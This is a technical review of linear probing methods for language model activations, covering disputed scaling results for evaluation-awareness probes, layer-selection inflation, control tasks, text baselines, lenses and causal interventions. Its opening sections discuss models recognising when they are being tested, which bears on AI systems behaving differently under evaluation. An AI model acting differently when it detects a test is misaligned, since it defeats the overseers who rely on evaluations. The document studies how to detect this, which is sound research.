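Researchers disagree about how probe results for evaluation awareness change with model size. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and it is Apollo Research's main reason for not trusting a model's replies alone.

Both sides use a probe that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built for Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They started from 203 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. They ran each question once with the answer that fits a test and once with the answer that fits real use, and saved the activation at the answer letter. The probe's direction is the average activation for the test answers minus the average for the real-use answers, scaled to length 1. To score a new text, they averaged over its tokens, as in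 the basic probe of Kramár and colleagues.

Across all 80 layers, the best AUROC on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset was 0.816, at layer 23 (a relative depth of 0.29). A random direction at that layer scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied this probe to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that the signal grows with model size as a power law across 15 models. They took the best layer of each model and plotted how far its AUROC was from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts the same as 0.7. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis. Qwen's scores did not rise with size, and they suspected that those models had seen test data in training. For the other four families, the paper lists only ten models: five sizes of Gemma 3,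 two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one gpt-oss.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) ran the same probe on more model sizes within each family.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 |
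| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 |

AUROC falls as the models grow in Gemma 2, while in Qwen2.5 it rises, falls and rises again. The best layer in Qwen2.5 also moves from the end of the small models to the very start of the large ones. Chaudhary and colleagues had also seen early peaks, at layer 2 of Qwen2.5 32B and layer 3 of Gemma 3 27B, and treated them as anomalies. Manek checked whether Qwen had memorised the test questions by asking each model to complete them from the first 60%. Qwen's completions matched the originals no better than Gemma's or Llama's.

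Manek suggests that larger models may represent a test more abstractly, which would let a probe read it from earlier layers. One reason to doubt this is that Manek built the probe's direction from answer letters but used it to score every token of a text. Manek warns that a high score therefore doesn't mean "more like a test".

The 14B result is especially hard to interpret. Manek counts layers from 1, so a relative depth of 0.021 in a 48-layer model is layer 1. Manek also reads each layer before its attention part, so an activation there is only the vector that the model stores for that token and contains nothing from the rest of the text. If the answer letters are always A or B, the difference between the two averages can only point along the line between the vectors for A and B, and this direction contains no information about tests. Scoring a text with it adds up a fixed number for each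 token, so the AUROC of 0.754 must come from the words in the prompts.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed that such a probe can easily pick up surface features. She trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate exam questions from messages people sent to a chatbot. When she had another model rewrite such messages in exam format, for example as multiple-choice questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect. The probe misclassified about 94% of the exam-format messages at every layer she reported, from 8 to 31, so choosing a different layer would not have helped.

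When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error fell to 7.2%. But the test prompts came from the same four collections as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections.

Neither trend is well established. The two studies have only Qwen models in common, and three sizes of Gemma 2 are a small sample for claiming a decline. Truth probes improved with model size in every family Wu and Wei tried, but we cannot yet use results from a small model to predict the AUROC or best layer of an evaluation-awareness probe on a large one.

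### Picking the best of 96 layers

Both studies picked each model's best layer by its score on the 400 prompts and then reported that same score. This favours deep models. Suppose no layer contained any information about sentiment, and the researcher's 400 test reviews were half favourable and half unfavourable. The AUROC at each layer would still vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard error of

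√(401 / (12 × 200 × 200)) = 0.029

Even if a probe performs at chance on every layer, its best score tends to rise with the number of layers. With 200 test prompts of each kind and independent scores, the best of GPT-2 small's 12 layers would average about 0.547, which is 1.63 standard errors above chance. The best of the largest GPT-3's 96 layers would average about 0.572, or 2.49 standard errors above chance, and a reader might mistake the difference for an effect of model size. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent. Choosing the layer whose score is furthest from 0.5 increases the inflation, because unusually low scores then count as well as high ones. Manek's test set also has 200 prompts of each kind. The best of 46 independent chance scores, one for each layer of Gemma 2 27B, would average 0.564 on a set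 of that size, not far below the reported 0.586.

The remedy is to choose the layer on data not used for the final score. The researcher can split her 1,600 training reviews 70/30, fit a probe at every layer on 1,120 of them and compare the layers on the other 480. She then refits the probe at the best layer on all 1,600 and scores it once on the 400 test reviews. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) describes a similar procedure, with a 70/30 split and a layer that stays fixed in all later tests. Acharya and colleagues also chose layers on separate data in their spelling study, and they tried 12 evenly spaced layers in every model so that deeper models got no extra chances at a high score.

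Choosing the layer on the test data inflates scores by amounts that vary a lot. It raised the scores of Acharya and colleagues by only 0.001 to 0.019. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the layer on one half of their held-out data and scored it on the other, the layer they had used throughout scored within 0.006 of the best one. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine of 36 cases, the apparent advantage of a middle layer over the model's output disappeared.

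*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) recommends choosing the layer on a small separate set, but its main results use the layer that scored best on the held-out data. Such scores are better read as upper limits, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does with some of its own.

### Which tokens to read, and reading every layer

Wu and Wei compared probes that read only the last token, as the sentiment probe does, with probes that read a plain average of the last 64 tokens or a weighted average with learned weights. With 100 labels, the last token gave the lowest error, 0.028 below the learned weights on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.065 below them on 32B. The learned weights had lower error than the last token from about 3,200 labels on the 1.5B model, 1,000 on the 7B and 316 on the 32B. With her 1,600 labels, the researcher should keep the last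 token on a small model and try learned weights on a large one.

A probe can also read all the layers, like the one Wu and Wei tested. On GPT-2 small it would have 12 × 768 = 9,216 weights, and on the largest GPT-3 it would have 96 × 12,288, or about 1.2 million. Reading all the layers avoids the inflated score that comes from picking the best of 96, but the probe needs many more labels before it beats the last-token probe.

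In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) combine activations in two steps, first across the tokens within each layer and then across the layers. They report that such probes are competitive with much larger models trained specifically for safety or sentiment classification. Their simplest version takes a plain average or maximum, and the largest has 35 million trainable parameters. More elaborate probes don't always perform better. When Wu and Wei replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network on a single layer, the AUROC changed by an average of −0.001 across 13 models.

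### The logit lens

An early readout for GPT-2 needed no training at all. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and called it the logit lens. It takes the product z·u, which gives a token's score at the end of the model, and replaces the final activation z with the activation x from any earlier layer:

token score = norm(x)·u

Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before this step. The log-odds of "true" against "false" then give a linear probe with fixed weights that works at every layer without labels.

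On GPT-2 XL, the logit lens decoded early layers into nonsense or rough guesses of the right kind of word, and middle layers often gave a good candidate for the next token. After the words "model with 175", for example, one guess was "million". Nostalgebraist's explanation for why the results made sense was that each layer only adds to the running sum, which keeps the coordinates roughly the same from layer to layer. A model could rotate its coordinates between layers and still compute the same answers, and then the logit lens would return nonsense.

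Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens did poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. OPT 125M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so size can't explain the failure.

Their repair, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

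token score = norm(Ax + b)·u

Training adjusts A and b so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This is a stitch between two layers of the same model, and like other stitches it needs no labels. The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens on every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports similar gains, with middle-layer accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 for the raw lens and 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned one. The tuned lens is large for wide models because A has d² entries per layer, about 590,000 for GPT-2 small and 151 million for the largest GPT-3.

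The Jacobian lens, a newer method from 2026, uses a matrix computed from the model itself rather than trained. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains that the matrix holds the average effect of a small change in the layer's activation on the final activations.

An ordinary trained probe avoids the logit lens's problem because it learns its weights at the layer it reads. But any method that applies the same weights across layers relies on an assumption that happened to hold in GPT-2.

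### What has changed inside models since GPT-2

**Activation scale.** GPT-2 normalises the input to each attention and feed-forward sublayer but not the running sum, so the sum tends to grow with depth. Many newer models work the same way, but the largest GPT-3 adds to the sum 192 times, compared with 24 for GPT-2 small. A few dimensions can also become far larger than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found that two dimensions dominated the variation in Pythia 12B's activations from layer 4 onward.

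The scale of the activations affects the penalty on large weights. If every activation becomes ten times larger, weights a tenth the size give the same scores, and a penalty on their squares falls to a hundredth. A penalty strength that suited GPT-2 small may therefore do almost nothing on a larger model. The usual fix is to standardise each column: subtract its average over the training texts and divide by its standard deviation. Wu and Wei did this and tried eight penalty strengths for each probe. For their all-layer probe, they divided each layer's activations by that layer's typical activation size, which keeps the layers with the largest activations from dominating.

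In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, or experts. The experts' output still goes into the running sum, so the probe builder can read the same place as before, but the size to put in the error formula changes. On a second such model, Gemma-4 26B-A4B, Wu and Wei again measured an error (0.071) between the formula's values for all 26 billion parameters (0.056) and for the four billion used per token (0.131). Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes also worked on two mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

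**Redesigned residual connections.** Some recent models no longer have the single running sum that GPT-2 probes read. DeepSeek's V4 models use manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which *mHC* (2025) introduced. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model keeps several parallel streams for each token. With X for all the streams together and F for what a layer computes, the update is

X(after) = B·X(before) + C·F(A·X(before))

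The matrix A combines the streams into one vector of d numbers as the layer's input, C distributes the layer's output across the streams, and B mixes the streams. A probe can read the combined vector, which has the usual width, or all the streams together. V4-Flash has four streams, so a probe that reads them all needs four times as many weights.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that V4-Flash mixes its streams modestly, mostly in early layers, and that layers 22 to 42 mainly carry them forward separately. A probe that reads only one of the four streams in those later layers could therefore miss information in the others. The study measured how the streams interact but did not test probes on them.

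Attention Residuals, from the Kimi team, remove the running sum altogether. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the input to layer ℓ:

a = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αv(ℓ−1)

Here v₀ is the token's embedding, the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers, and the last α belongs to layer ℓ−1. The weights α sum to 1, and the model recomputes them for each token and layer. The closest equivalent to the old residual stream is a, the list that each layer receives. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a version that uses fewer resources by keeping a partial sum within each group of four transformer blocks and attending to the completed groups before it. Code written for GPT-2 that saves the running sum could save only the current group's partial sum.

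**Instruction training and chat templates.** An assistant model receives each message inside a chat template, which adds fixed markers and labels to show who is speaking, so the last token of the prompt is usually part of the template. For Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei read the line break after the label that introduces the assistant's reply. For a fair comparison, they used the same template for base and instruction-trained models. Instruction training lowered the truth probe's error from 0.111 to 0.096 on OLMo-3 7B and from 0.072 to 0.062 on the 32B model. Nearly all of the gain came from the first stage of instruction training, which uses example answers.

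The template can change the result. Chaudhary and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with three templates, and the default gave a substantially higher peak AUROC than the other two. A probe builder should therefore use the template that will be used in deployment, and refit the probe if the template changes. Some readouts still work after instruction training, though. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, an assistant trained from LLaMA. On chat conversations, it did about as well as a lens fitted to Vicuna itself.

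When a model reasons before it answers, a builder has to decide whether to read at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning or in the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reads at 11 points across all three. It takes its layers from a range identified in earlier work, 38% to 92% of the model's depth, so the new labels did not influence the choice. Trying all 96 layers at 11 points would instead give 1,056 scores to choose from. With no real signal, the best of 1,056 independent scores on the 400 test reviews would average about 0.594, so the builder has to use the separate data to choose the token as well as the layer.

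## Why a high score in a wider model needs new controls

Choosing the layer on separate reviews stops a deep model from scoring better just because it has more layers to try. Greater width can also inflate a probe's score. A linear probe on the largest GPT-3 has 16 times as many weights as one on GPT-2 small, and a probe with enough weights can fit meaningless labels.

### How many random labels a linear probe can fit

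A linear probe calls a review favourable when its score is above zero, so it splits the space of activations with a flat boundary. The boundary is a line if each activation has two numbers and a plane if it has three. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling N points such a boundary can reproduce without a mistake. For activations of width d and a probe with a constant term, the number is

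2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The points have to be in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on one line. Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can reproduce give opposite corners the same label.

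When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, the number of possible labellings. The probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can satisfy d + 1 equations, one for each text. For larger N, the share of labellings that the probe can reproduce equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. This share falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around N = 2(d + 1).

| Texts with random labels | Chance of a perfect fit at width 768 | Chance of a perfect fit at width 12,288 |
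|---|---|---|
| 769 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1,538 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 6% | 100% |
| 5,000 | below 1 in 10^500 | 100% |
| 24,578 | practically zero | 50% |

At GPT-3's width, a linear probe can perfectly separate up to 12,289 randomly labelled training texts. With 1,600 such texts, a probe on GPT-2 small has a 6% chance of separating the two groups perfectly, while a probe on GPT-3 always does. With 5,000 training texts, a perfect fit to them on GPT-2 small is strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, but the same result on GPT-3 provides no such evidence.

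Held-out texts expose this kind of fit, because a probe that has fitted random labels will have an AUROC near 0.5 on 400 new reviews, whatever its width. The penalty on large weights also helps, because fitting random labels usually takes much larger weights than fitting a real pattern. Without a penalty, logistic regression on separable data never converges, since larger weights always reduce the training loss a little more. A probe trained on 5,000 reviews might work without the penalty on GPT-2 small, but not on GPT-3.

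Activations also tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. Li and Subramani counted how many perpendicular directions it takes to cover 90% of the variation. The middle layer of GPT-2 small needed one direction out of 768, while Llama 3.1 8B needed 2,051 out of 4,096. This difference matters only with the penalty, which discourages a probe from using directions with little variation. A penalised probe on Llama therefore has far more usable directions than one on GPT-2 small, and the gap is much larger than the widths suggest. Uneven variation doesn't change Cover's count, because squeezing the points along an axis leaves the same labellings separable.

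Some researchers reduce the number of activation dimensions before fitting a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 784 questions and activations of width 2,048, so a probe could have fitted any labels. The study kept only the 16 directions with the most variation, which leaves a probe with 17 parameters and no realistic chance of fitting 784 random labels. However, the probe can't detect a property stored outside those 16 directions.

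### Control tasks and selectivity

A held-out test reveals when a probe has fitted pure noise, but not when it has memorised something that recurs in the test set. For example, a probe for parts of speech might learn to recognise the word "table" and remember that it is a noun, which would be little evidence that the model represents nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this memorisation by giving each distinct word a random label, keeping that label wherever the word appears, and training the same kind of probe on these labels. Only a probe that recognises words and memorises their labels can do well on this control task. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

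Suppose a test set has 100 words and two possible labels, and 80 of the words also appeared in training. The best possible control score is about 90, because a probe can remember 80 labels and guess about half of the other 20 correctly. Probe A gets 95 words right on the real task and 88 on the control task, so its selectivity is 7. Probe B gets 93 and 60, so its selectivity is 33. Probe B is better evidence about the model, even though its score on the real task is slightly lower.

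Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a language model older than GPT-2, with 45 part-of-speech labels.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network gains 0.1 points of accuracy over the plain linear probe but loses most of the selectivity. Restricting the linear probe to rank 10, so that its weights can use only ten directions of the activation, barely reduces accuracy on the real task. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

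A 45-label linear probe has 34,605 parameters at GPT-2 small's width and 553,005 at GPT-3's, so it has more room to memorise, and the selectivity measured on GPT-2 small may no longer hold. Li and Subramani measured selectivity across models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. For a word's grammatical form, it was 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages, which suggests that a linear probe does not start memorising at the larger size. For a word's dictionary form, it was near zero everywhere. This is hard to avoid because the dictionary form depends almost entirely on which word it is, so predicting it is nearly the same task as the control, which assigns random labels to words.

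Critics have questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but has only one label in a control task, so the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the control score does not depend on the probe alone. Its prompt-based probing method got 74.48% on the control task, which by Hewitt and Liang's measure made it the least selective method tested, although other experiments in the same study suggested the opposite. The model's activations may also help with the control task, since they contain the word's identity. If a larger model stores word identity more cleanly, selectivity could fall even if the probe is no worse.

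Many later studies simplify the control by shuffling the labels of individual texts. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs, but omits the rule that a word always gets the same label. Without that rule, nothing learned in training helps on the test set, so the control score stays near chance and selectivity adds little to an ordinary held-out score. Shuffling can still catch mistakes, such as test texts leaking into the training set.

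A better control bases its random labels on whatever the probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would correct its answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave every position its own random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity against the second control, with an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

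If a probe memorises anything in the researcher's data, it is probably which film each review is about. To test this, she could assign one random label to all the reviews of each film and train a probe on those labels. If that probe does well on held-out reviews, it can recognise films, and some of the sentiment probe's score may come from remembering which films people liked. She could then put all of a film's reviews in either the training set or the test set, so that remembering films no longer helps.

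### Scores that need no trained model

An untrained model has the same design as the real one but random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, a difference that the accuracies barely show.

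Other baselines use only the text. A word-count classifier replaces the activation with one column for each word or pair of words, usually weighted so that rare words count for more, and then fits a logistic regression as before. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed for ten emotions, and this classifier got 54.6% right. A probe on the model's initial word vectors, before any layer, got 54.5%, and the best probe, at layer 11, got 63.6%. Shuffled labels gave 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The best probe therefore beat guessing by about 54 points, but the word-count classifier beat it by about 45 without using the model's activations.

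*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) found a larger advantage for activations when probes sorted questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use for how demanding a question is. Certain verbs indicate the level, such as "define" for the lowest and "design" for the highest. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a much smaller advantage for probes that detect replies written to please the user. Lee and Kondor ran the comparison for the probes they moved from Qwen to Mistral.

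| Property | Guessing | Word counts | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten emotions (accuracy) | 10% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Six levels of question (accuracy) | 16.7% | 73% | 90% |
| Sentiment (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sycophancy about facts, Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Sycophancy about facts, Gemma 3 12B (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

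Activations help in classifying sentiment because sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". The Gemma probe has the highest AUROC in the table but provides the weakest evidence about a model's internals, because Gemma's sycophantic replies are easy to recognise from their words alone.

Single features, such as prompt length, deserve the same check. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested question length, the number of capitalised words, digits and commas, and whether the question contains a year. It counts only a probe's margin over the strongest baseline as evidence.

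A baseline can also fall well below chance, so 0.5 isn't always the right comparison. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined published probes that separate true statements from false ones in Llama 2. In one test, the probes were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. A classifier given only the wording got every test statement wrong, presumably because the clues in the wording had reversed. The published probe was right 7% of the time on the 13B model and 55% on the 70B model. The 13B probe had learned something nearly as misleading as the wording, and the 70B probe was close to guessing, so neither had found a general direction for truth on this test. A researcher who had tried only one model would have described the failure differently.

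Minimal pairs, like those Wu and Wei used for their scaling laws, address the problem in the data instead. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) built them for sentiment in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. It wrote each outcome in eight versions that differed in tone or intended reader, for a total of 3,536 texts. They split the data by event, so that no event appeared in both training and test.

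### Information a model has and information it uses

Even a probe that beats all these baselines shows only that a property can be read from the activations, and the model may not use it. Suppose GPT-2 small's activations encode whether a review is favourable, but the model doesn't use this to predict the next word. A probe would score just as well as if the model did.

To test use, researchers change the activation and watch the output. If v is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, subtracting the part of the activation that lies along v removes it:

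x′ = x − (x·v)v

With x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), x·v is 2.0, so x′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new score x′·v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The model then runs its remaining layers from x′, and the researcher checks whether its answer has changed. In a swap, she also adds the component along v from a text of the opposite kind. In steering, she adds a multiple of v without removing anything.

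If the output stays the same after the removal, the model may still use the property, since it may hold a second copy in another direction. Fitting a new probe then will show whether the information is still readable. If the output changes, the researcher needs to check that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would not have changed it as much, usually by comparing with random directions.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, showed that the features a good probe reads can differ greatly from those the model uses. They took an existing truth probe for Gemma 2 9B, an assistant model, and gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activation down into latents, which they ranked both by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's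 choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings.

The team then removed groups of latents and counted changed answers. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of latents that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. On held-out statements the gap in changed answers was narrower, at 12% for shared latents and 9% for probe-only ones. Removing the probe-only latents changed the probe's score the most, by 24% compared with 5% for the shared ones. Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", so they were not more truthful.

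The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked models whether one thing causes another, then reversed the question. A linear probe could read the direction of causation from the activations in cases where the model's "Yes" or "No" did not express it.

### The sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and larger models

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues carried out most of these tests for sentiment. They made favourable prompts by filling the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", and unfavourable prompts with words such as "horrible" and "hated". They looked for a sentiment direction in five ways, including logistic regression and the difference between the average favourable and unfavourable activations.

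In GPT-2 small's first layer, the five directions agreed closely, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A random direction scored 0.02 or less. On ordinary web text, GPT-4 labeled 89% of the tokens with the most extreme scores on the logistic regression direction (the top and bottom 0.1%) as positive or negative words. By layer 10, the scores also reflected negation. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" scored as negative in early layers but as positive by layer 10.

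Adding negative multiples of the sentiment direction to GPT-2 small's first layer gradually turned the continuation of a glowing review negative while the text stayed coherent. Tigges and colleagues also found nine attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) that account for most of the model's performance on the template. Replacing these heads' activity at the adjective and the verb with activity from the opposite review reversed the model's prediction in 97% of cases. Replacing only the part along the sentiment direction reversed it in 58.3%. So GPT-2 small uses the direction but does not rely on it alone.

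The swap was repeated on EleutherAI's 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with template reviews and short phrases from real reviews. Distributed alignment search (DAS), one of the five methods, looks for the direction whose swap changes the output most.

| Direction found by | Template verdicts reversed | Real-review verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
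| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random choice | 0% | 0.6% |

Logistic regression, the method the researcher uses, finds a direction that does almost as well as DAS on the template but reverses only about one in six verdicts on real reviews. Some of the gap arises because DAS trains on the output and may push activations into states the model never reaches by itself, a risk Tigges and colleagues warn about. Each figure is also the best across all layers, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

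Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia reduced its accuracy on the selected reviews from 100% to 62%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the DAS direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model stores much of the sentiment information at punctuation after the words that express it, where a probe that reads only adjectives would miss it.

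The finding had thus held up in causal tests on models up to about 20 times the size of GPT-2 small. Du and colleagues studied the question in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, with less tidy results. They computed a shared direction from the average difference between favourable and unfavourable versions of the same event. It held up well on new events, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 across tones and intended readers. But it accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference within a single pair. Much of the rest is bound to reflect wording specific to the event, though part of it tracked tone and audience more closely than would be expected with shuffled labels.

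In these models, a single direction therefore describes the average well but an individual review poorly. Du and colleagues also steered Llama along the tone directions, which produced the intended tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons and kept the requested sentiment 98.7% of the time. They did not remove the shared sentiment direction to see whether the models' verdicts depend on it, so that part of the GPT-2 finding remains untested in their three models.

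### Syntax probes and grammar tests

If models used the information a probe reads, you would expect models with better probe scores to do better at the matching task. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including four sizes of GPT-2.

The team trained three kinds of syntax probe on sentences whose grammatical structure is known. The structural probe learns a linear map under which the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the sentence's parse tree, which connects each word to the one it depends on. A second version restricts the map to rotation and stretching, and the head-word probe picks out the word that each word depends on. A probe's score is the share of links it recovers, and for each model the team used the layer with the best score. The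 results for GPT-2 small and the largest GPT-2 closely matched earlier work, which suggests the training method was sound.

The grammar test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict BLiMP accuracy from each probe's score.

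| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, rotation and stretching only | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe recovers ten percentage points more of the links scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes differs reliably from zero, and probe scores account for at most 5% of the variation between models.

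The structural probes predicted performance on only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, the agreement between words like "herself" and the noun they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result because a control probe they trained to recover the similarity of word meanings, rather than syntax, predicted performance on irregular word forms.

In three of four hard sets of sentence pairs, the probe's success at finding the link that decides the answer matched the model's success on the same pair only 40–60% of the time in most models, which is about chance. In 59 of the 67 sets, fewer than five of the 32 models had clearly better probe scores on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong.

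The result does not prove that no connection exists. Most models scored between roughly 78% and 86% on BLiMP, which leaves little variation to explain, and 32 models are too few to rule out a modest effect. The sample also mixes GPT-style models with others, such as BERT relatives, whose sentence probabilities the team had to estimate differently. Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions, so a model may still use the structure the probes recover. But a higher syntax-probe score on a larger model is not evidence that the model handles grammar better.

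### What to reuse and what to run again

All of these checks can be used on models larger than GPT-2 small, but the results carry over for only a few of them.

| Check | What the colleague can reuse | What needs a new run |
|---|---|---|
| Cover's count | the formula | nothing, once the new width and number of texts are known |
| Word-count and length classifiers | the scores, if the texts and labels are the same | the scores, if the labels describe the model's own replies |
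| Minimal pairs | the texts | the probe's score on them |
| Control task | the random labels | the control score and the selectivity |
| Untrained model | the recipe | a random-weight copy of the new model, and a probe on it |
| Removing, swapping or steering | the steps and the prompts | the direction, the layer and every measured effect |

The researcher's word-count score on the 2,000 film reviews is the same for GPT-2 small and GPT-3, because it doesn't use a language model. The sycophancy baseline has to be recomputed for each model, because Llama and Gemma wrote different replies, and word counts separated sycophantic replies from the others far better for Gemma than for Llama.

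A probe's direction outperforms random directions more easily in wider models. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, where d is the model's width, or 0.036 at width 768 and 0.009 at 12,288. A cosine of 0.05 between two sentiment directions is therefore unremarkable in GPT-2 small but more than five standard deviations from zero in GPT-3. Removing one random direction takes away on average 1/d of an activation's squared length, which is 0.13% in GPT-2 small and 0.008% in GPT-3, so this control will have almost no effect in the wider model. A fairer control removes a direction that accounts for as much of the activation's squared length as the probe's direction does. One candidate is the direction of a probe for an unrelated property.

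Interventions also require more access than probes, which need only a copy of the activations. Removing a direction means editing the activations while the model runs. An outside evaluator with structured access could run a control task by sending the same texts again with random labels. Testing whether the model uses the property would require the company to let the evaluator's code change activations at a chosen layer, and to return the model's new output.

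## Whether a probe holds up on real traffic

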